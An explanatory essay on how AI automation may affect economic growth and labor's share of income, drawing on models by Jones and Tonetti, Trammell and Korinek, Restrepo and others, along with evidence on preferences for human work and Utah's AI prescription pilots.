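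Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treating AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. In their model, the tasks that are hardest to improve can limit growth no matter how many other tasks machines take over.

Suppose machines and people each do a fixed list of tasks, machines earn 40 percent of income, and the task elasticity is 0.3. If machines become ten times as productive, output rises only 24 percent, capital's share of income drops to 0.3 percent, and the average wage doubles.

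In this example, machines get better only at tasks they already do. AI also takes over new tasks, which displaces workers and lowers the labor share. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the effects of improvement and displacement can offset each other for a long time. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's effect when tasks are complements, so capital's share grows. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model the automation of visual tasks and project that the labor share will fall and then recover, as AI and labor change from substitutes to complements.

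### The income share of computers

Computers are the best historical example of a plentiful input that earns little. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one to invert.

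Computers' share of American business income has fallen to 3.0 percent, below the 3.7 percent share before the dot-com boom, according to Jones and Tonetti. Their data were published in December 2024, so the figures exclude most of the boom in AI data centers, which could raise the share again.

Over the years when computers' share of income fell, labor's share fell by much more, so the income went to other capital or to profits rather than to workers as a group.

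### What infinitely productive AI would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate the most that AI could add to output by doing a fixed set of tasks. When the task elasticity σ is below one, each task enters the CES production function raised to a negative power, so its term shrinks to zero as its quantity goes to infinity. The other tasks then determine output:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

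Here s is the share of GDP that the automated tasks earned before they were automated. Software earns about 2 percent of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labor's two-thirds share, or one third of GDP.

| Task elasticity | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

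Jones and Tonetti report an 18 percent gain from infinite cognitive work at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. That gain is slightly less than the formula gives, and it is small because the economy still needs the other two thirds of its tasks, which have not improved.

Under the formula, infinitely plentiful AI earns nothing, because nobody pays for something in unlimited supply. Physical workers and the owners of other capital each received a third of income before, and each group now receives half. Physical workers' pay rises almost 80 percent, but cognitive workers lose all of theirs, so the labor share falls from 67 to 50 percent and workers' total pay falls 11 percent. Plentiful AI therefore makes the remaining human work more valuable but doesn't necessarily raise labor's share.

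All of this assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by at least 48 percent instead of 19 percent. But the newcomers would hold down pay in those tasks, at least until firms built more equipment for them to use.

### How much past growth came from automation?

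To judge how quickly AI might overcome these limits, Jones and Tonetti first estimate what automation has contributed since 1950. Unless otherwise noted, the figures here come from their March 2026 draft, though they published a newer version in November.

They start from the idea that a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. If payroll software costs exactly as much as a payroll clerk, the firm gains nothing in the month it buys the software. It gains over the following decade, as software improves faster than a clerk would have. This gives

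productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. The baseline combines people's improvement at their own tasks with all other sources of growth. Separating the two terms requires knowing how quickly machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency records.

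Jones and Tonetti got this information from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period. They then asked it to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade, and averaged the answers. For American private business, the estimated automated share of tasks rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

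As people do fewer tasks, more hours of labor go into each one. With σ at 0.3, this concentration raises the effective productivity of labor by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. The actual increase was 2.3 percent a year, which leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 percent. Total factor productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

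A baseline near zero could be right even though workers today seem far more capable than those of 1950. Schooling is already counted separately in the productivity data, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, writes much better essays than a graduate did in 1950.

They also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would not have happened. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent. Labor would have received nearly all the income of a much poorer country, so a high labor share is not necessarily good for workers.

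### Three futures for the labor share

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds. In one, machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. The long-run labor share depends on the last few tasks:

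| Assumption about the last tasks | Long-run labor share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 0% | Accelerates without limit |
| The human fraction shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | About 64% | 19% a year at the historical speed, without limit at the computer industry's |
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | 100% | Falls to 0.5% a year |

The last row is consistent with Korinek and Suh's finding that wages collapse when the remaining human tasks can't occupy everyone. By Korinek and Suh's formula, if machines can do 97 percent of tasks, people stay scarce only if machines can do more than 32 times as much work as all people together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the amount of work machines can do eventually exceeds any such multiple, so even 3 percent of tasks is enough to employ everyone at rising wages. If machines took over tasks quickly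 but remained few or expensive, the same 3 percent would not protect workers.

In the middle case, labor keeps about 64 percent of income because Jones and Tonetti chose a particular formula for how much harder each remaining task is to automate. They fitted the formula to past data, which can't show how hard the last tasks will be. If automation continues at its historical speed, the three cases look the same for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell from a stable labor share in 2050 which one to expect.

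At the historical speed, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. At the computer industry's speed, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No real economy can reach infinite income, so that date is only when the model stops making sense.

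The faster simulation starts in 2020, but output per hour in American business has grown only 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. The simulation's dates are therefore best read as years counted from whenever machines in general start improving as quickly as computers have.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Jones and Tonetti choose a task elasticity of 0.3 because estimates of the capital-labor elasticity, which is an upper bound on it, mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates rule out high values but do not favor 0.3 over 0.1. In the growth accounting, a value of 0.5 implies a baseline of −0.9 percent a year, which would mean people have been getting worse at their work or the economy has become steadily more wasteful. If ChatGPT's dates are right, this is a reason to prefer a lower value.

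Later versions seem to use an even lower elasticity. The blogger Bayesian Investor cites 0.2 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that, in the model, making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The 68 percent loss follows from an elasticity of 0.2; at 0.3, the loss would be 39 percent.

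Either loss seems too large for most tasks worth 1 percent of GDP, because people find ways around a failure. In Neely's example, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026. More than 1,000 flights were late, but crews did the calculations by hand. An elasticity of 0.2 may be right for the first hours of a failure and too low for the years over which an economy adapts to AI.

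The estimated speed of past automation matters even more. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimates, the gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Most growth would then have come from people getting better at their work, or from sources unrelated to automation. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That seems fair, because a language model's estimate of how much bookkeeping was automated in 1957 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

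Their results have also changed between versions. In the January version, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The March figure is 87 percent. The simulated gain in income by 2060 at the historical speed went from 19 percent in January to 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. Growth in 2040 at the faster speed rose from just under 10 percent to 13 percent. The slow path has stayed slow throughout, but the fast path is much less certain.

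Critics object that the model assumes this slowness. Automation speeds up in the simulations, but they take the rate at which machines improve from the decades before general-purpose AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the growth accounting reasonable but sees nothing specific to AI in the model. It includes no AI that improves itself and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. It also assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task, though inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on the tasks that limit overall output.

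Inventors had those reasons in the past too. Health care and education have been getting more expensive for decades, so inventors could have made a lot of money by automating them, and the historical pace already reflects whatever they achieved. Coey's point about digital workers is harder to answer. The model's results are pessimistic because human labor grows slowly, and a digital worker that could do the remaining tasks would remove that limit.

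Bayesian Investor thinks robots will match people at general physical work around 2030. After that, he expects the elasticity to matter little for wages, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labor. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. This projection is another extrapolation from the past, so it would miss the break that Bayesian Investor predicts. Over the past 50 years, robots became able each year to do about 2 percent of the physical work they couldn't yet do, close to the pace ChatGPT estimated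 for the whole economy. This similarity gives some support to Jones and Tonetti's history, though the robot figure measures what robots can do rather than what firms use them for.

### Bottlenecks in practice

Programming gives the most direct evidence so far, because AI has changed it more than most work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade customers to use it.

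We would expect this if coding and the rest of the work are complements, but it doesn't prove that they are. Suppose coding activity rises by the full 180 percent and the other work stays the same. A 30 percent rise in releases then implies a task elasticity of 0.3 if coding was half the cost of a release, but about one if it was a quarter. Low demand for new software could also explain the result, since firms have little reason to release programs that nobody will download.

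*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking AI's work as the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99 percent of the execution, the 1 percent that is essential human oversight limits output. This fits the engineer who spends most of her time reviewing AI's attempts. Human oversight would no longer limit output wherever AI could also do the checking, as computers already do for mathematical proofs written in a formal language.

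Radiology is an example of how a weak link can raise pay. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports in his slides that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones suggests that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its wage, while automating all of them lowers it, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers. Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

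The final step may also come suddenly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several consecutive steps without a person in between. Small improvements in AI can then produce large jumps in productivity. A software team might gain little while a person has to check AI-written code before AI tests it, then gain a great deal when AI becomes reliable enough to write, check and test the code itself. If so, the 30 percent rise in releases is a poor guide to the effect of the next improvement in AI.

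## Would buyers still pay for work because a human does it?

Some work could stay human even if machines could do it just as well, because buyers want a person to do it. Part of what a concert audience pays for is watching someone play, which a robot couldn't offer even if it played the sonata perfectly. If people spend enough on such services, labor keeps a share of income even under full automation.

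That share depends on how fast spending on human services grows as people get richer. Suppose the average person earns $60,000 and spends 5 percent of it, or $3,000, on services that only people provide. Machines make everything else, so the labor share is also 5 percent. Income then grows a hundredfold, to $6 million. The elasticity in the table is the percentage increase in spending on human services, including any increase due to higher prices, when income rises by 1 percent.

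| Elasticity | Spending on human services | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $119,000 | 2% |
| 1 | $300,000 | 5% |
| 1.2 | $754,000 | 13% |
| 1.5 | $3,000,000 | 50% |

In the first row the labor share falls by more than half, yet spending on human services rises 40-fold. If the same number of people provide them, their pay rises 40-fold too. The elasticity depends partly on taste, but it is also lower if buyers readily switch to machine-made substitutes as these become cheaper and better.

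### How a mild preference could be enough

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Trammell starts from the fact that machines can multiply but the number of workers per person cannot. Labor's share then rises if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of an additional one by more than half, because their price falls faster than their quantity grows and people spend less on them relative to human services.

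His example measures a person's satisfaction as

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so nobody needs human services or cares about them very much. Prices are proportional to what one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services. If L stays at 1, the labor share is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. With ten units of goods, people have almost no use for more.

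Human services are also a luxury in this example. When K averages 5 per person, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of her budget on them.

Most growth models exclude this outcome by assumption. They combine everything into a single output that people either consume or invest, so labor keeps its share only if it also limits the production of machines. Trammell thinks it is more realistic to assume that robots can build robots while consumers still want human performers. Most models also assume that rich and poor people spend the same share of their budgets on each good, so no good can be a luxury.

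### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

Human services would have to compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, and with things people never get enough of. Armies and advertisers care about having more than their rivals, so they may keep buying no matter how much they already have. Some people would spend almost any amount on a longer life or on charity. If machines provide even one such good and it comes to dominate spending, the labor share goes to zero. Neither these goods nor human performance is close to dominating spending today. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

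Human services also take up the buyer's time. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might refuse even a free theater ticket because they would rather spend the evening on the machine-made kind. This has not happened in chess so far. Computers have outplayed the best people for decades, but, as Trammell acknowledges, people still spend more to watch humans play.

His most important argument is that inventors keep creating new goods for people to spend on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all further income on singers. Singers still receive almost none of that income today, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because competitors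 invented other drinks that people liked, without having to copy it exactly.

In his research on the American labor share, Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce, and that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised the labor share, but it fell because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

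Trammell concludes that the preference for human work will probably slow the decline of the labor share but not reverse it. The comparisons with singers and soda can't prove this, since the desire for human company may be stronger than loyalty to a soda. But they make it risky to assume that people will run out of other things to buy, especially if AI is inventing them. Even if labor kept a substantial share, most of it could go to a few star performers.

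### Nostalgic jobs and the relational sector

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society chooses to reserve for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even after machines can do everything, because they have the same effect on wages as tasks that machines can't do.

This result depends on whether the tasks reserved for humans complement everything else. That may be true of judges if a larger economy has more disputes. It is less plausible for handmade pottery, because people who find it too expensive can buy something else. If human and machine services are substitutes, adding machines lowers labor's share even if some people still buy handmade pottery.

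Korinek and Suh also give two reasons why nostalgic jobs may not last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people could become hard to justify. A robot priest might also pass for a human one, particularly if it made a few mistakes on purpose.

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that spending and jobs will move into a "relational sector", where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer wants. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the arts, which he says already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, explain over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest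 fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Most of those 50 million people do work that machines can't yet do, so we can't tell from their number how many jobs would survive only because buyers prefer humans. Trammell, in a comment on Imas's essay, objects to predicting the future from what rich people buy now. The spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends money today, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

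Imas accepts that labor's share may fall and argues only that it will remain substantial. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the share goes to zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough and new human services do not. Trammell's objection therefore seems to rule out using today's spending patterns to forecast the distant future. Imas could still be right about the next decade or two, if incomes rise before many new products arrive.

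Imas's best example is a doctor. AI might do the paperwork and the diagnosis, while patients pay extra for a person to explain the result and offer support. There would still be doctors, but perhaps for only a small part of the hours they work now. Imas says economists lack the data to know how much extra patients would pay, or for which tasks.

### What people pay when the money is real

Most people say they would pay more for human work, but they behave differently in experiments. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent said they would pay more for creative work made by a human.

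Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written. Half were led to believe that an acclaimed author wrote it, and the rest knew that it came from ChatGPT. Those who knew rated the story lower. But when participants were asked midway through how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. Even among the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made almost no difference to the offers. Participants made these decisions privately, however, and some people may buy human-made work partly to be seen supporting it.

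Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested what happens when quality differs too, using a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed some of the games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human help. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the human ones, so a human label would have had to raise offers by more than a quarter to make up the difference. Buyers rated games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, higher than games by amateurs, but they still offered more for the AI's games.

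Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers weren't told who designed each game and 6.0 cents when they were, a statistically insignificant difference. Buyers paid no more for human-designed games even when they knew that the money would go to the designer. But they played each game for only about a minute and never met its designer.

Buyers seem to pay extra for a human maker when the object is unique. Imas and Graelin Mandel ran experiments in which people bid on art prints. Imas reports that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and an AI-made print by 21 percent. He told Patel that a sole human-made print was worth much more than an AI-made one, but that its price dropped a lot if the artist made 500 copies. Such a premium would help a portrait painter more than an illustrator whose work appears on thousands of packages.

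Artists can charge more for human-made work only if buyers know a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60 percent right. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favorite, and this held for AI-made pictures too. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favorite. Without reliable labels, sellers of AI art can therefore benefit from the preference for human art.

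Some taxi riders pay extra to avoid a human driver. The median ride in a driverless Waymo cost $17.25 in late 2025, compared with $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison company Obi. An earlier Obi report found that 70 percent of riders who had tried Waymo preferred it (In Business Phoenix, *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*). Waymo's higher fares may partly reflect a shortage of its cars, but riders who wanted a human driver could have had one for less.

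The experiments are evidence against a general premium for human work. But we can learn little from stories, games and taxi rides about nursing, therapy or ministry, where the relationship may be most of the service, and those cases matter most to Imas's argument.

### Where the law requires a person

A law can keep people in a job whether or not buyers want them there. The law firm Quarles explains in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most American states' medical laws assume a licensed human issues every prescription. Utah is testing exceptions in which physicians do less as the AI is shown to work well.

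Doctronic's AI system has been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions there since January 2026. A physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Patients pay $4 per renewal.

In October, Utah also let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

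Loosening the review removes most of the human work. Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and takes three minutes to check a renewal. Each check then costs $7.50, more than the patient pays for the renewal. Checking only one in ten lowers the average to 75 cents per renewal. Every prescription must still carry a licensed physician's name, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but one physician could put her name on thousands of them. The requirement may then protect the income of a few license holders without preserving many jobs.

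Professional bodies can resist such changes. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The state approved Nolla's pilot six months later. Each exemption lasts at most 12 months and can be extended up to twice, so the ordinary rules return unless legislators or regulators change them.

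## When would automation make economic growth explosive?

Income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones points out, while engines, electricity and computers automated one kind of work after another. Full automation might break this pattern. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual pace. Aghion and colleagues use stricter definitions, in which either the growth rate rises without limit (Type I) or output becomes infinite at a finite date (Type II, also called a singularity). In practice, a singularity in a model means that growth accelerates until something the model leaves out limits it.

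### Why growth has been steady

Saving alone can't keep an economy growing. With a capital share of one third, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent. Each added machine raises output by less than the one before, and eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. Long-run growth depends on new ideas, which until now have come from people.

Ideas also get harder to find. A common model of technology Z is

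growth rate of Z = research effort / Z^β

where β measures how fast the difficulty rises. If β is 3, research effort has to grow eightfold each time technology doubles just to keep technology growing at the same rate. Technology can then grow only a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is about what Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimate for the economy as a whole, according to Trammell and Korinek.

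For most of history, population growth depended partly on output. Bigger harvests fed more people, who had more ideas, which led to bigger harvests. Erdil and Besiroglu think this loop explains why growth sped up over the centuries, though data on the distant past are poor. The loop broke when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children. AI labor could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers.

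### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines can do all production, but nobody has any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek write output as A × K + B × L, where A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If households invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at

s × A − δ

With a saving rate (s) of 25 percent, annual output per unit of capital (A) of 0.5 and depreciation (δ) of 5 percent, the economy grows 7.5 percent a year. Growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate, because an extra machine no longer needs an operator, but it speeds up only if A rises. If inventors keep improving the machines, A keeps rising and growth accelerates without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

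Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to pass 30 percent a year without any technical progress. Their condition is

hardware cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If AI matched the efficiency of the human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations a second, the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough to make growth explosive. But if an AI worker needed ten times as much compute, the same saving rate would give growth of only about 6 percent, and wear on the chips could cancel all of that growth.

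Trammell and Korinek argue that technical progress raises wages, so even a robot that never gets cheaper eventually becomes worth building. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply about $424,000 of capital per American worker. With capital receiving a third of income, a machine that could do everything a worker does, and lasted as long as other equipment, would already be worth building if it cost less than about $850,000.

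Scarce land and minerals would slow this kind of growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output grows 20 times as fast as technology if land and minerals always receive 5 percent of income. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would produce growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when capital receives a third of income and people are still necessary. But if nothing can replace the scarce inputs, their share of income rises toward 100 percent and they eventually hold back growth.

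### Restrepo's model with and without a singularity

Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does all the research. Human work becomes negligible next to compute, Q. Leaving out constants,

Y = Z × Q

growth rate of Z = Q / Z^β

Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a given rate g. Technology can grow steadily only if Z^β grows as fast as Q, so Z grows at g/β. Output grows at the sum of the two rates:

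g + g/β = g(1 + 1/β)

He concludes that automated research raises growth but doesn't produce a singularity, because a singularity would take an exploding amount of compute. Growth could still be explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, since with β at 3, output grows 30 percent a year if compute grows 22 percent a year.

The conclusion depends on where the compute comes from. Suppose the economy instead spends a fixed share s of its output on chips, and chips never wear out. Then

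dQ/dt = s × Z × Q

dZ/dt = Q × Z^(1 − β)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dZ/dQ = Z^(−β)/s. Integrating this shows that Z^(1 + β) eventually grows in proportion to Q, so Z is proportional to Q^(1/(1 + β)). Putting that into the first equation gives

dQ/dt = constant × Q^(1 + 1/(1 + β))

The exponent is above one, so compute grows faster the more of it there is. If compute starts out growing at rate g₀, it becomes infinite after (1 + β)/g₀ years. With β at 3 and initial growth of 10 percent a year, that takes 40 years:

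| Year | Growth of compute, per year | Growth of output, per year | Compute, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 16 times |
| 30 | 40% | 50% | 256 times |
| 35 | 80% | 100% | 4,096 times |

These rates are continuously compounded. A higher β delays the singularity but never prevents it, because doubling compute already doubles output, so any improvement in technology makes output more than double. Depreciation can prevent the singularity if the economy can't replace chips as fast as they wear out.

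Limited energy would end this process long before compute became infinite. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would equal the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface in about 32 years. More efficient chips could postpone the limit, but not indefinitely. Compute would reach Restrepo's ceiling of 10^54 operations a second in 75 years even if it grew steadily at the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year.

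Delays also limit growth, because companies need months to train a model and longer to build a chip plant. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a model in which new ideas add to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, though growth is still much faster than exponential. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in adding AI workers reduce their predicted growth only slightly. Delays therefore matter much more for whether a model has a singularity than for whether growth passes 30 percent.

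### How much would machines have to do?

Restrepo's model assumes full automation. Aghion and colleagues show that, with a task elasticity of one, a singularity can happen even if people still do some of the work. Let a be the fraction of production tasks that machines do and r the fraction of research tasks. Capital grows with output, so each time technology doubles, capital eventually doubles 1/(1 − a) times and research effort doubles r/(1 − a) times. The difficulty of finding ideas doubles β times. Research therefore gets ahead of the difficulty, and growth explodes, if

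r / (1 − a) > β

| Production tasks automated | Research tasks automated | r / (1 − a) | Singularity if β = 3? | Singularity if β = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | All | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Half | Half | 1 | No | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All | Any | No limit | Yes | Yes |

The last step of the published proof is wrong. Jones notes the error in the margin of his online copy and credits Trammell with a correct proof. He has since added a link to another correct proof, written by ChatGPT.

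The task elasticity matters more than the exact percentages. If it is below one, as most evidence suggests, the remaining human tasks limit growth. Aghion and colleagues find that a singularity then requires machines to do every task. The remaining human tasks are also why growth rises so slowly in Jones and Tonetti's simulation when automation proceeds at its historical speed.

The first row of the table represents an economy that automates research before most production. With a β of 3, growth doesn't explode. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth rises only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But there could be a burst of progress first. They estimate that if AI were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been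 doubling about every ten months.

β may also be much lower for AI than for the economy as a whole. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them, which implies a β of 0.2. The compute needed for many AI capabilities has halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than that, so β for software may be slightly below one. Trammell and Korinek warn that these figures ignore ideas borrowed from other industries and inputs other than researchers. If progress also requires data from the real world, virtual researchers could run short of that too. Aghion and colleagues add that AI may be better at fishing for ideas but "would not change what is in the pond".

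### Several feedback loops at once

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output leads to more spending on research, which raises output further. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone.

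For example, suppose each doubling of research effort improves software by 0.95 doublings. If software does its own research, effort also rises by 0.95 doublings, which isn't quite enough to keep up with the growing difficulty, so progress slows. Now suppose better software also raises output, and the extra income buys enough new chips to add another 0.1 doublings of effort. Effort then rises by 1.05 doublings in total, so progress accelerates.

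A small amount of automation in the wider economy can therefore make a large difference if software research is already close to the threshold. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding because it rules out the slow final tasks that hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

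Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the chance that automated software research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year at 60 percent. These odds are judgments based on uncertain estimates of research returns. The odds for software would be lower if experiments and researchers are close to perfect complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

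*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, includes more of the obstacles. One module turns investment into compute, another turns compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into output, part of which goes back into AI. Expanding quickly is costly, and energy, waste heat and scarce inputs can limit growth. Users choose the parameters, so *GATE* is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for forecasting. It may overstate investment, because a planner who knows the future decides how much to invest. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which would probably reduce investment. On the other hand, *GATE* leaves out all technical progress outside AI.

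### Rules, competition and other obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and find none of them decisive. They take regulation seriously, but think it would have to last and cover the whole world to prevent explosive growth, even as AI keeps getting cheaper to train. They object that many of the other arguments include no estimate of how much growth an obstacle would still allow. A shortage of land, for example, may rule out a singularity without ruling out growth of 20 percent a year.

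They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that number, because it relies on growth models used far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. This caution seems right, since an economy growing 30 percent a year would need new sites, permits and grid connections at a pace that no growth model describes.

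Competition could also weaken the incentive to do research. A firm that invents a better battery earns extra profit only until someone invents a better one still. If AI shortens that period from ten years to ten weeks, the firm may not recover the cost of inventing it. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, research has an automated step and a human step. Faster automation makes the human step less rewarding, and in the limit innovation tapers off.

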